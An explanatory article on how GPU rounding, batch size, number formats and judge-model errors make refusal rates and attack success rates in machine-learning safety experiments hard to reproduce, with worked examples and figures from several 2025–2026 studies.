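# Nondeterminism and numerical precision in reproducing machine-learning safety experiments

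## What does it mean to reproduce a safety experiment, and where does rounding come in?

A machine-learning safety experiment measures how often a model does something its developers don't want it to do. Researchers usually test whether a chat model helps with harmful requests, and they may test whether slightly altering a picture causes an image classifier to label it wrongly. They publish the result as a rate, which others use to compare models, rank attack methods or decide whether a model is ready for release. Using the rate in these ways assumes that a second laboratory running the same test on the same model would get about the same result.

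Re-running a safety experiment may not give the same result. Chat models choose their words partly at random. Even with this randomness switched off, two runs can produce different outputs, because computers round the numbers they work with, and different machines and programs round at different points in the calculation. Getting different outputs from what the experimenter regards as the same inputs and settings is called nondeterminism. Researchers have not always considered rounding important. The organisers of the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, assumed in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that re-running an experiment on a different computer made a negligible difference.

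### One experiment, from request to rate

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a common kind of refusal test and repeated it enough times to show where variation enters. The test used 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no attack wording added. Four open chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each wrote replies of at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). A judge then labeled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The judge here was another language model, but it can also be a rule that looks for certain phrases, or a person. The refusal rate, which is the share of replies labeled as refusal, ranged from 78.5% for Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Qwen 3 8B.

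A test of an attack follows the same steps, except that the attack method first rewrites the request or changes the model's settings to make compliance more likely. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack obtains output that the judge considers harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this rate counts requests, not attempts, so its definition must include the number of attempts per request. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. One published attack used 392 attempts, which would give a 98% chance of at least one success if p were 1%. Two laboratories that count attempts differently are therefore measuring different quantities, and controlling numerical error will not make their results agree.

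Chance affects the result even before the model generates any text, because the requests are a sample of all the harmful things people might ask. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. But a laboratory that reuses the original list is using the same sample, so this source of error largely cancels out when the two laboratories' results are compared.

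Results can also vary because of how the software chooses tokens. At each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature setting controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should produce the same draws. Larsen used five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, an average of 19.4% of prompts received more than one label across the five seeds.

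At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the seed has no effect on the choice. The figure at temperature zero should therefore have been 0%, but it was 7.8%. Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical replies under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences to rounding on the GPU, the processor that runs the model, while it handled many requests together. This is the likely explanation, though the experiment did not isolate rounding as the cause.

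Some of the 7.8% came from the judge. Larsen looked at the prompts whose five greedy replies were identical, so any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. It was running at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. Swapping the judge matters more than re-running it. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of replies, and the most common disagreement was over whether a reply was a refusal or a partial compliance. The scoring rule also has an effect. Over all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once under the three-way scheme, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

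A judge can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and then repetition does nothing to reveal it. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. The first figure follows if the judge catches 90% of that system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the second if the shares are 76% and 16%. A second laboratory using the same judge would reproduce this spurious gap faithfully.

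A limit on reply length can contribute to a judge model's errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cut replies off at 128 tokens and labelled 400 pairs of them by hand to check the judge. For one of the three chat models tested, the judge found harm in 21.1% of replies, while the human labels implied a rate of 38.3%. Many replies had opened with something like a refusal, then begun to comply before reaching the limit. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared in it, whereas the human reader also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver that content.

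### Four standards of reproduction

Because variation can enter in so many places, "we reproduced the result" can mean several things. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed competing definitions and defined reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to draw the same conclusions from an experiment by following its documentation. This definition allows for degrees. The raw outcomes may match, they may differ but lead to the same interpretation under the same analysis, or only the conclusion may be the same. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) similarly distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. For safety experiments, it helps to separate four standards.

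The strictest standard for reproducing a safety experiment is identical bits, meaning that every number the model computes, and so every character it writes, is the same in both runs. A program has run-to-run determinism if it meets this standard on one machine every time it receives the same inputs. The next standard is identical labels, where the wording may differ but each prompt gets the same verdict. This is Gundersen's matching outcome. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an image-classification example in which every picture must receive the same label as in the original experiment. A looser standard is the same rate within error, and the loosest is the same conclusion, for instance that model A refuses more often than model B.

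One comparison in Kaya's data clearly fails the strict standards but passes a loose one. As a baseline, Kaya compared three chat models with copies that store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, a change that barely affected the models' likelihood on reference text. All replies used greedy decoding, and Kaya had confirmed on two of the models that repeating a run with the same weights gave identical text. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the originals' token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The rates of harmful output changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and the interval for each change included zero.

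The gap between how often bits match and how often labels match can be even wider when the model has less to write. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list and produce no free text. They ran the same 9-billion-parameter model in two inference engines, the software that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. None of the 2,400 records was bit-identical between the engines, but the chosen option changed in only 6 (0.25%). These were not safety tests, and a single choice gives a rounding difference far fewer chances to grow than a reply of several hundred tokens.

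A study can fail the first standard and still meet the last because each step from bits to conclusion discards information. Thousands of differently worded replies all count as refusals, and label changes in opposite directions cancel out when the rate is calculated. A conclusion also usually holds over a wide range of rates. For example, if one attack succeeds on 60% of requests and another on 30%, a three-point change in either rate doesn't alter their ranking.

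An experiment's numbers can reproduce even when its conclusion does not. Suppose two attacks score 31% and 29% in one laboratory, and 29% and 31% in another. Each rate has reproduced well within error, but the conclusion about which attack is stronger has reversed. An experiment can therefore tolerate less numerical variation when its conclusion depends on a small difference.

The strictest standard isn't the best one for every purpose. An engineer debugging the serving software wants identical bits, and someone who claims that a particular prompt defeats a particular model needs at least that prompt's label to stay the same in a rerun. But bit-identical agreement is weak support for a general claim. Gundersen remarks that when other investigators run the same program on the same hardware, it means only that "someone else pushes a button". Reaching the same conclusion on a different machine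 with different software is a harder test.

### Flips, churn and shift

Comparing two runs prompt by prompt calls for three terms. A flip is a change in one prompt's label between two conditions. Churn is the share of prompts whose label flips, in either direction. Shift is the net change in the rate between two conditions tested on the same prompts. Take 100 harmful requests, run twice, of which 5 flip each way:

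| | Second run: refused | Second run: complied |
|---|---|---|
| **First run: refused** | 65 | 5 |
| **First run: complied** | 5 | 25 |

The model complied with 30 requests in each run, so the shift is 0. Ten requests changed label, so the churn is 10%. Readers who saw only the two compliance rates would think the runs agreed perfectly, while those who saw only the churn would think something had gone badly wrong with the model.

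The way the flips divide helps separate noise from a real effect. If a change of conditions has no net effect, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so ten flips in 100 prompts would be expected to split 5 and 5. With 9 flips towards compliance and 1 towards refusal, the churn is still 10%, but the shift is 8 points, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The exact McNemar test, which Kaya uses throughout, calculates this probability. Even a shift of zero on so few prompts is compatible with a modest real effect, because ten flips leave a margin of roughly 6 points on either side.

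Papers do not all use these words the same way. Larsen's "flip rate" is the share of prompts that receive more than one label anywhere in a set of 5 or 20 runs. It never falls as runs are added, so it is not comparable with churn between two runs. An apparent flip may also be a scoring error. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) read 63 candidate flips by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour.

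### How computers store numbers

Computers round numbers because they store each one in a fixed amount of space. The usual scheme, floating point, works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits called the exponent holds the power of two, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the digits. For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2². More exponent bits allow larger and smaller numbers, and more mantissa bits put the representable numbers closer together. NVIDIA's *TensorFloat-32 in the A100 GPU Accelerates AI Training, HPC up to 20x* compares a format to a ruler, where the exponent determines the length and the mantissa determines how finely it is marked.

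| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00098 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | about 65,500 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but is less precise. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) gives it about three significant decimal digits, compared with eight for FP32. The gaps between representable numbers also widen as the numbers get larger. Seven mantissa bits allow 128 steps between one power of two and the next, so BF16 values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 2 apart between 256 and 512, which means BF16 cannot represent 257.

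TF32 is a special case because programs do not store numbers in it. NVIDIA describes it as a mode of its GPUs' matrix circuits, which convert FP32 inputs to TF32 immediately before a matrix multiplication or convolution and leave everything else in FP32. An experimenter can therefore store numbers in FP32 but multiply them with ten mantissa bits.

### Why the order of addition matters

When each step of a sum is rounded, the order in which the numbers are added can change the total, unlike in school arithmetic. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230, it gets 1234, rounds to 1230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is called non-associative because rounding can make its result depend on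 how the numbers are grouped.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in the formats that language models use. BF16 can represent 1.0 and 1.0078 but nothing between them, so a result in that gap rounds down if it is below the midpoint of about 1.0039 and up if it is above.

- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
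- Large number early: 0.0016 + 1.0 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds down to 1.0.

FP32, which rounds much more finely, gives about 1.0043 in both orders. But when Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the result depends on the order in both formats. In BF16 the two answers are about 0.2002 and 0.2012. In FP32 they differ only in the eighth decimal place, a gap about 65,000 times smaller. Longer lists can produce more distinct totals. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay published by the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

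A language model performs an enormous number of these additions. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, runs on the GPU as a small low-level program called a kernel. Much of a kernel's work is reduction, which means adding up a list of numbers to produce one. For speed, a kernel may divide the list among many processor cores and then combine their partial sums, and how it divides the list determines the reduction order. Adding the same numbers in the same order gives the same total every time, even with rounding. Results diverge when the order changes, which can happen with a different GPU, software version, or batch size (the number of requests the machine is processing together).

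Whether such a difference affects a safety paper's results depends on where it occurs. Suppose the BF16 sum above were the logit for the first word of a refusal, and the first word of a compliant reply had a logit of exactly 1.0. One order of addition puts the refusal ahead, and the other leaves the two words tied. Under greedy decoding, a discrepancy of that size does not change which token is chosen if the leading token is well ahead. When the top logits are close, it can change the token, and the model then continues from a different opening. Kaya explains the label changes in the 8-bit copies by saying that many replies in that test were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a small disturbance to an early token could change the verdict in either direction.

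## Why can the same model answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero?

Temperature zero uses greedy decoding, so two runs can differ only if their logits differ. Rounding makes logits depend on the order in which numbers are added, but that doesn't explain why the order would change when the same program runs the same prompt on the same machine. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the GPU's threads, the many small streams of work it runs in parallel, finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. The other is that the software adds numbers in a different order when it processes a different number of requests at once.

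Repeating exactly the same computation can distinguish these explanations. The result will sometimes change if thread timing is the cause, but never if batch size is the cause, because then outputs change only when the workload does. The difference matters because experimenters can control batch size but not thread timing.

### Thread timing

Suppose 100 GPU cores each hold one number, and the GPU needs the total. One method is atomic addition, in which each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as that number is ready. The hardware counts every number exactly once but does not fix the order. If a core finishes earlier on one run than on another, the order can change, and with it the rounded total. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation, writing that thread scheduling sets the order of a sum. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) also attribute the order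 to whatever else is running on the GPU at the time.

In a September 2025 essay for Thinking Machines, Horace He disputed this explanation. He argued that a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits, normally contains no atomic additions because there is usually enough independent work for each core to compute a whole sum alone. When a kernel does divide a sum among cores, it can combine the partial sums in a fixed order, either in a separate clean-up step or by having the cores add their results in turn. He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and got a result that was identical to the last bit every time.

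Tests on whole models also suggest that thread timing is not the main cause. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a model twice on its own before running it as part of a batch. The two solo runs matched on every token in every valid experiment, but the batched runs sometimes differed. Kaya's repeated runs also gave identical text. Thread timing varies from one run to the next whether or not the batch changes, so if it were the main cause, the solo runs should have differed too.

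Thread timing still matters in some operations. Thinking Machines names two that run much slower without atomic additions: scatter-add, which adds values into chosen positions of an array, and the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel. Ordinary text generation doesn't involve a backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust a model's weights during training. But some attacks and robustness tests do compute gradients, and atomic additions can affect their results.

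Sums across several GPUs may be another exception. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes them as often nondeterministic. Horace He notes that adding in the switch that connects the GPUs is deterministic on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and on the older Hopper chips with recent software. An experimenter who uses several GPUs should therefore check that exact repeats give the same output.

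### Batch size

He also showed that batch size alone can change a result. He multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including the original one, by the same matrix. Mathematically, the extra rows should not affect the first, but the two answers for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs exaggerate the gap because each sum combined thousands of products as large as a million that mostly cancelled out. Rerunning the script gives the same discrepancy, so the multiplication is deterministic from run to run. However, it is not batch-invariant, which means a request's result can depend on how many others the machine processes with it.

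A public chat service processes many users' requests together, and *CoRun* (2026) describes how modern servers admit new requests and retire finished ones between one step of the model and the next. Someone who sends the same prompt twice cannot know how busy the server was each time. The number of users can alter the last few bits of the numbers computed for a reply, although the other users' words don't enter it. The server would give the same replies if it received the same requests at the same moments, but no individual user could arrange that. Thinking Machines concludes that varying load is the main reason why nearly all language-model services are nondeterministic at temperature zero. Services that run on CPUs instead of GPUs have the same problem.

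The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which He removed the suspected cause. He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. He then substituted batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, and all 1,000 replies were identical. Thread timing would still have varied after the substitution, so it can't have caused the differences, though the experiment covered only one prompt on one model.

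### How batch size changes the order of addition

Most operations in a forward pass treat each number separately, so batch size doesn't normally affect them. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, however, add up lists of numbers. Engineers design the kernels for these three operations to keep as many GPU cores busy as possible, and the best way to do that depends on how much work there is.

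Normalisation is the simplest case. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Normalisation rescales this list, typically by dividing it by the square root of the average squared value, so the kernel has to add up the squares. With many tokens to process, it can give each list to one core, which adds the squares from beginning to end. With only a few tokens, most of the cores would be idle, so a fast kernel divides each list among several cores and then adds their partial sums. For a list of four numbers, the calculation changes from

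((a + b) + c) + d  to  (a + b) + (c + d),

and rounding can make the two totals differ.

In matrix multiplication, each number in the output is a sum of K products. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and usually gives each tile to one core, which computes complete sums. During text generation, each request adds only one row per step, so a small batch produces few tiles. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output, which makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a GPU. When there are too few tiles, the software may switch to split-K, which divides each sum among several cores.

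Tile size can also change the order. The GPU's matrix circuits process a whole block of numbers with one instruction, and instructions for different block sizes may add the numbers in different orders. A batch of 32 would leave a block with room for 256 rows mostly empty, so a kernel for smaller blocks is faster. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix circuits at all. According to *LLM-42* (2026), matrix multiplication is the most common and most time-consuming operation that adds up lists, so engineers have a strong reason to tune it to the batch size.

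Split-K may explain some of the confusion about thread timing. Zhang and colleagues list it as a source of nondeterminism because, they say, thread scheduling determines how the partial sums combine. This is true if the kernel uses atomic additions to combine them. If the kernel combines them in a fixed order, split-K gives the same answer on every repeat, but that answer can still differ from the unsplit method's. A related method, stream-K, divides the sums differently for different tiles, so even a request's position in the batch can affect its result.

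Attention lets the model use earlier tokens to compute the next one. For each earlier token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. To process a new token, it computes a weighted sum of all the cached values. Each request has only one new token per step, so when the batch is small and the cache is long, the kernel splits the cache into sections and gives them to different cores. If the cache holds 1,000 tokens and the kernel needs four sections to occupy the GPU, each section covers 250 tokens. On a busier server, two sections of 500 might be enough, so the same values would be added in different groups.

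The order can also depend on how the software divides up a single request. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. A 128-token prompt that arrives all at once fills four blocks. If 80 of its tokens are already in the cache, they take up three blocks and the remaining 48 take up two, for a total of five. Inference engines routinely create such differences. *Vosti* (2026) describes how they process long prompts in pieces, share or recompute parts of the cache, and check several candidate tokens at once. A laboratory with its own server can therefore get different results even if it always sends the same number of requests.

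A change of batch size doesn't always change the result, because software libraries use the same method over a range of sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching altered the gap between the top two logits in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, running in BF16 on one GPU:

| Length of text (tokens) | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
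| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The abrupt zeros fit the batch explanation well, since there's no reason for thread timing to stop mattering at particular sizes. They also mean that a laboratory that tested this model only with 512-token texts would find perfect agreement and miss the differences that appear with shorter ones. The sizes at which the effect disappears probably depend on the model, GPU and library, and the study didn't test how stable they are.

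### Different numbers and types of GPU

Laboratories often divide a model among several GPUs, either because it is too large for one or to make it run faster. In a common arrangement called tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every large weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues explain why the number of GPUs then affects the result. Some matrices divide in such a way that each GPU computes complete output numbers, and joining these together requires no addition. Others divide along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. If X is the input, W the weight matrix and C the number of GPUs, the output is then

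XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C,

where each GPU computes one term. Going from two GPUs to four replaces two long partial sums with four shorter ones. This kind of division occurs twice in each layer of a standard model, so a model with 32 layers adds up partial sums from different GPUs 64 times for every token.

If every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and handles a share of the requests, adding GPUs only changes the batch size on each one. If each GPU holds different layers instead, dividing the model this way doesn't change the sums.

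Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of tensor parallelism by running models on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with batches of 8, 16 and 32. They used random sampling with fixed seeds, so numerical differences were the only intended source of variation. On every problem in AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B gave a different output in each of the 12 combinations. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of distinct outputs per problem only to 7.9. With these kernels, batch size no longer changed the output on one or two GPUs, but it still did on four and eight, and the one-GPU output differed from the two-GPU output. Batch size probably had no effect on two GPUs because two partial sums can be grouped in only one way. This pattern allows up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 distinct outputs, close to the measured average. Also fixing the order of addition across GPUs made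 all 12 outputs identical.

Changing the type of GPU can change the result even if the number of GPUs and the batch stay the same. GPU generations differ in their matrix instructions and number of cores, so the fastest way to divide up a sum differs too. *IsoMoE* (2026) adds that different hardware rounds intermediate results differently, so even the same order of addition might not give the same bits. Therefore, even if one laboratory gets the same output on every run, a second laboratory with different GPUs might not get that output.

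### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A rounding error changes the chosen token only when the highest logits are nearly tied. If an error moves each logit by at most ε, it can reverse the order of two tokens only when their logits are within 2ε of each other, since the higher logit can fall by ε while the lower one rises by ε.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from a model running in BF16. Two replies to the same question were identical until the most likely next words were "know" and "have". One run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit for "know" was about 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run and equal or very slightly lower in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125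 apart. If the logits were in that range, one rounding step in one logit was enough to change the word.

Larger samples confirm that changes happen at near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had their small model predict the next token at 32,640 points in fixed texts, using FP16. Batching changed the top token at 62 of those points. All 62 were among the 4.3% of points where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. In a comparison of number formats on a single GPU, batching changed 320 predictions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. BF16's rounding steps are eight times as large as FP16's, and batching disturbed the logit gap about eight times as much in BF16.

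The near-tie account doesn't fit every model equally well. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched replies with a batch-invariant reference for five models. When a token changed in four of them, the reference token was among the top two candidates 94 to 99% of the time and always among the top three. In the fifth, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out long chains of working before it answers, the reference token was in the top two only 70% of the time and outside the top 50 in about a tenth of cases. Those cases may have involved larger disturbances, though the study doesn't establish their cause.

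Once one token changes, all the later ones may differ, because the model takes its own earlier output as input. In He's test, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical for their first 102 tokens. At token 103, just after his date of birth, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later differences brought the total to 80 distinct replies. The first split made little difference to the meaning, unlike a split between refusing and complying.

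Longer answers have more opportunities to diverge. As an illustration, suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, and assume that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one change in n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is 9.5% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of 10,000. Real rates can be much higher. Chu and colleagues found changes at 0.3 to 1.3% of steps on mathematics and programming problems, counting only steps at which the two replies had not already diverged. Even at 0.3%, the same formula gives a 26% chance of divergence within 100 tokens and 95% within 1,000.

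The assumption of independence is unrealistic, however. The replies in He's experiment contained 102,000 tokens in total before any of them differed, and then eight replies changed at the same position. Near-ties tend to occur at the same places each time the model answers a given prompt. Some prompts will therefore probably diverge on many reruns and others on none, and an average rate per token can't show which ones will diverge.

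Researchers disagree about whether errors also build up as an answer gets longer. Yuan and colleagues describe small errors accumulating over a long chain of reasoning, and *LLM-42* describes drift passing from one step to the next. Chu and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the cached keys and values in a batched run were from those in the reference run. The distance showed no upward trend before the first changed token, then jumped at least twelvefold at that token. This suggests that long answers diverge more because they contain more near-ties between candidate tokens, rather than because numerical error steadily grows. Most of their runs stopped at 1,024 tokens, so they don't establish whether the same is true over the tens of thousands of tokens that reasoning models can produce.

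### Variation across twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these factors affect benchmark scores by testing four models in 12 configurations. The configurations combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in three number formats, always with greedy decoding. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24 and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

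| Test and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 1.30 | 0 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0 |

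FP32 nearly eliminated the variation, but it took about twice the memory and running time of BF16. Results usually varied less with FP16 than with BF16. The reasoning models varied more than the others on most of these tests, as one would expect from their longer answers. They could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models.

The 9.15 in the first row has become the study's best-known result, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". It is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. The same model varied by only 1.04 points on MATH500.

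The figure is also surprisingly high for a 30-problem test. If an independent coin toss decided whether each of the 30 answers was right, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. The variation should be smaller than that, because some problems are presumably easy or hard enough for the model to get the same result every time. Chance may have inflated the estimate, since a standard deviation from 12 results has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. A change of configuration may also have moved many answers in the same direction. Across the three batch sizes, the standard deviation was 13.5 points on four L40S GPUs and 3.3 on two, although three scores are too few to estimate either reliably.

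Yuan and colleagues also found that the 12 outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were not all identical for 99.6% of MATH500 problems in BF16, 86.0% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32, although the paper's main text gives the last figure as 2.2%. The first difference came on average at token 65 in BF16, token 395 in FP16 and token 1,826 in FP32. Accuracy in BF16 still varied by only about one point. Different chains of reasoning often reached the same result, and changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would have offset each other.

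These were tests of mathematics, so the percentages don't apply to refusal rates. Replies in a refusal test are usually shorter, which gives them fewer chances to diverge, but the score may depend heavily on the first few words.

### Variation in token probabilities

Comparing texts reveals a numerical difference only when it is large enough to change a token. Fu and colleagues measured the probabilities directly. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on four types of accelerator, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, always using a single device. They ran each of ten test questions alongside 1, 3, 7 or 15 other randomly chosen questions and repeated each configuration 50 times. At each step, they compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, stopping when the text of any run diverged.

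About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was concentrated among tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. It was very small near 0 and 1, although the underlying logits varied by similar amounts throughout. The explanation lies in the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, it gives the first one a probability of

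p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is again the difference between the logits. If the tokens are tied, raising d by 0.1 increases p from 50% to 52.5%. If the first token already has a probability of 99%, the same change increases it only to 99.1%.

The probabilities varied by a similar amount across all four models, all four accelerators, and versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that some models give less stable answers because they more often assign nearly equal probabilities to the top tokens or write longer replies, not because their arithmetic is noisier. The study did not test whether the accelerators agreed with each other, so two accelerators with similar variation may still give different answers.

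Studies disagree on whether large or small batches are more stable, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues measured the spread over repeated runs with randomly chosen companion prompts and found that variation increased with batch size. Yuan and colleagues measured the spread across GPU types and counts and found that variation tended to decrease with batch size, though the differences were modest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batched run with a solo run and found that the size of the disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. These results do not support recommending a particular batch size as the most reproducible, although keeping the same size in both runs removes one source of difference.

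Fu's results also bear on tests at higher temperatures, where the software draws tokens at random. A small change in the tokens' probabilities can change which one it draws, so a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same reply. Fu and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could estimate a model's sensitivity from a single run by counting the tokens with probabilities well away from 0 and 1. They didn't test how well this estimate predicts actual changes in the text. In a safety experiment, it would also show only how often the wording is likely to change, not how often a refusal would become a compliant reply.

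## How often does the serving setup change a refusal or the verdict on an attack?

Changing the batch size rarely changes a refusal. When Kadadekar ran the same prompts through the same small models at different batch sizes, a human reader confirmed a change of behaviour in about 0.16% of cases. In a larger test of 15 models, automated scoring found changes in 0.00% to 2.39% of cases, depending on the model. On the 876 requests that Larsen used, 0.16% would be one or two changes and 2.39% would be about 21. Raising the temperature, repeating an attack's random search or changing the judge can each alter far more labels than changing the batch size does.

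### Batch size

Kadadekar's 2026 ICML workshop paper combines four experiments, all using greedy decoding, so random sampling could not change a result. The first covered 31,410 scored results from three chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Three of the six prompt sets concerned safety: plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts (requests reworded to get past a model's refusals) and questions that test for social bias. The other three tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Kadadekar used these capability questions as a control, reasoning that if batching only changes the wording at random, safety and capability labels should flip about equally often.

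Safety labels at first appeared to flip more often than capability labels, in 0.51% of cases compared with 0.14%. A smaller repeat, on a subset with a higher share of unstable prompts, gave 1.68% and 0.42%. But an automated scorer had assigned these labels, and Kadadekar's manual review confirmed only 17 of the 63 apparent flips. Kadadekar attributes the other 46 to scoring errors, such as failing to recognise a reworded refusal. The corrected safety rate of 0.16% is almost the same as the uncorrected capability rate. Scoring errors could therefore explain most of the apparent difference, since a refusal is easier to misread than a multiple-choice answer.

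The corrected rate is uncertain too. A single reviewer read the 63 cases, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The review also covered only cases in which the automated label had changed, so it could remove false flips but not find real ones that the scorer had missed.

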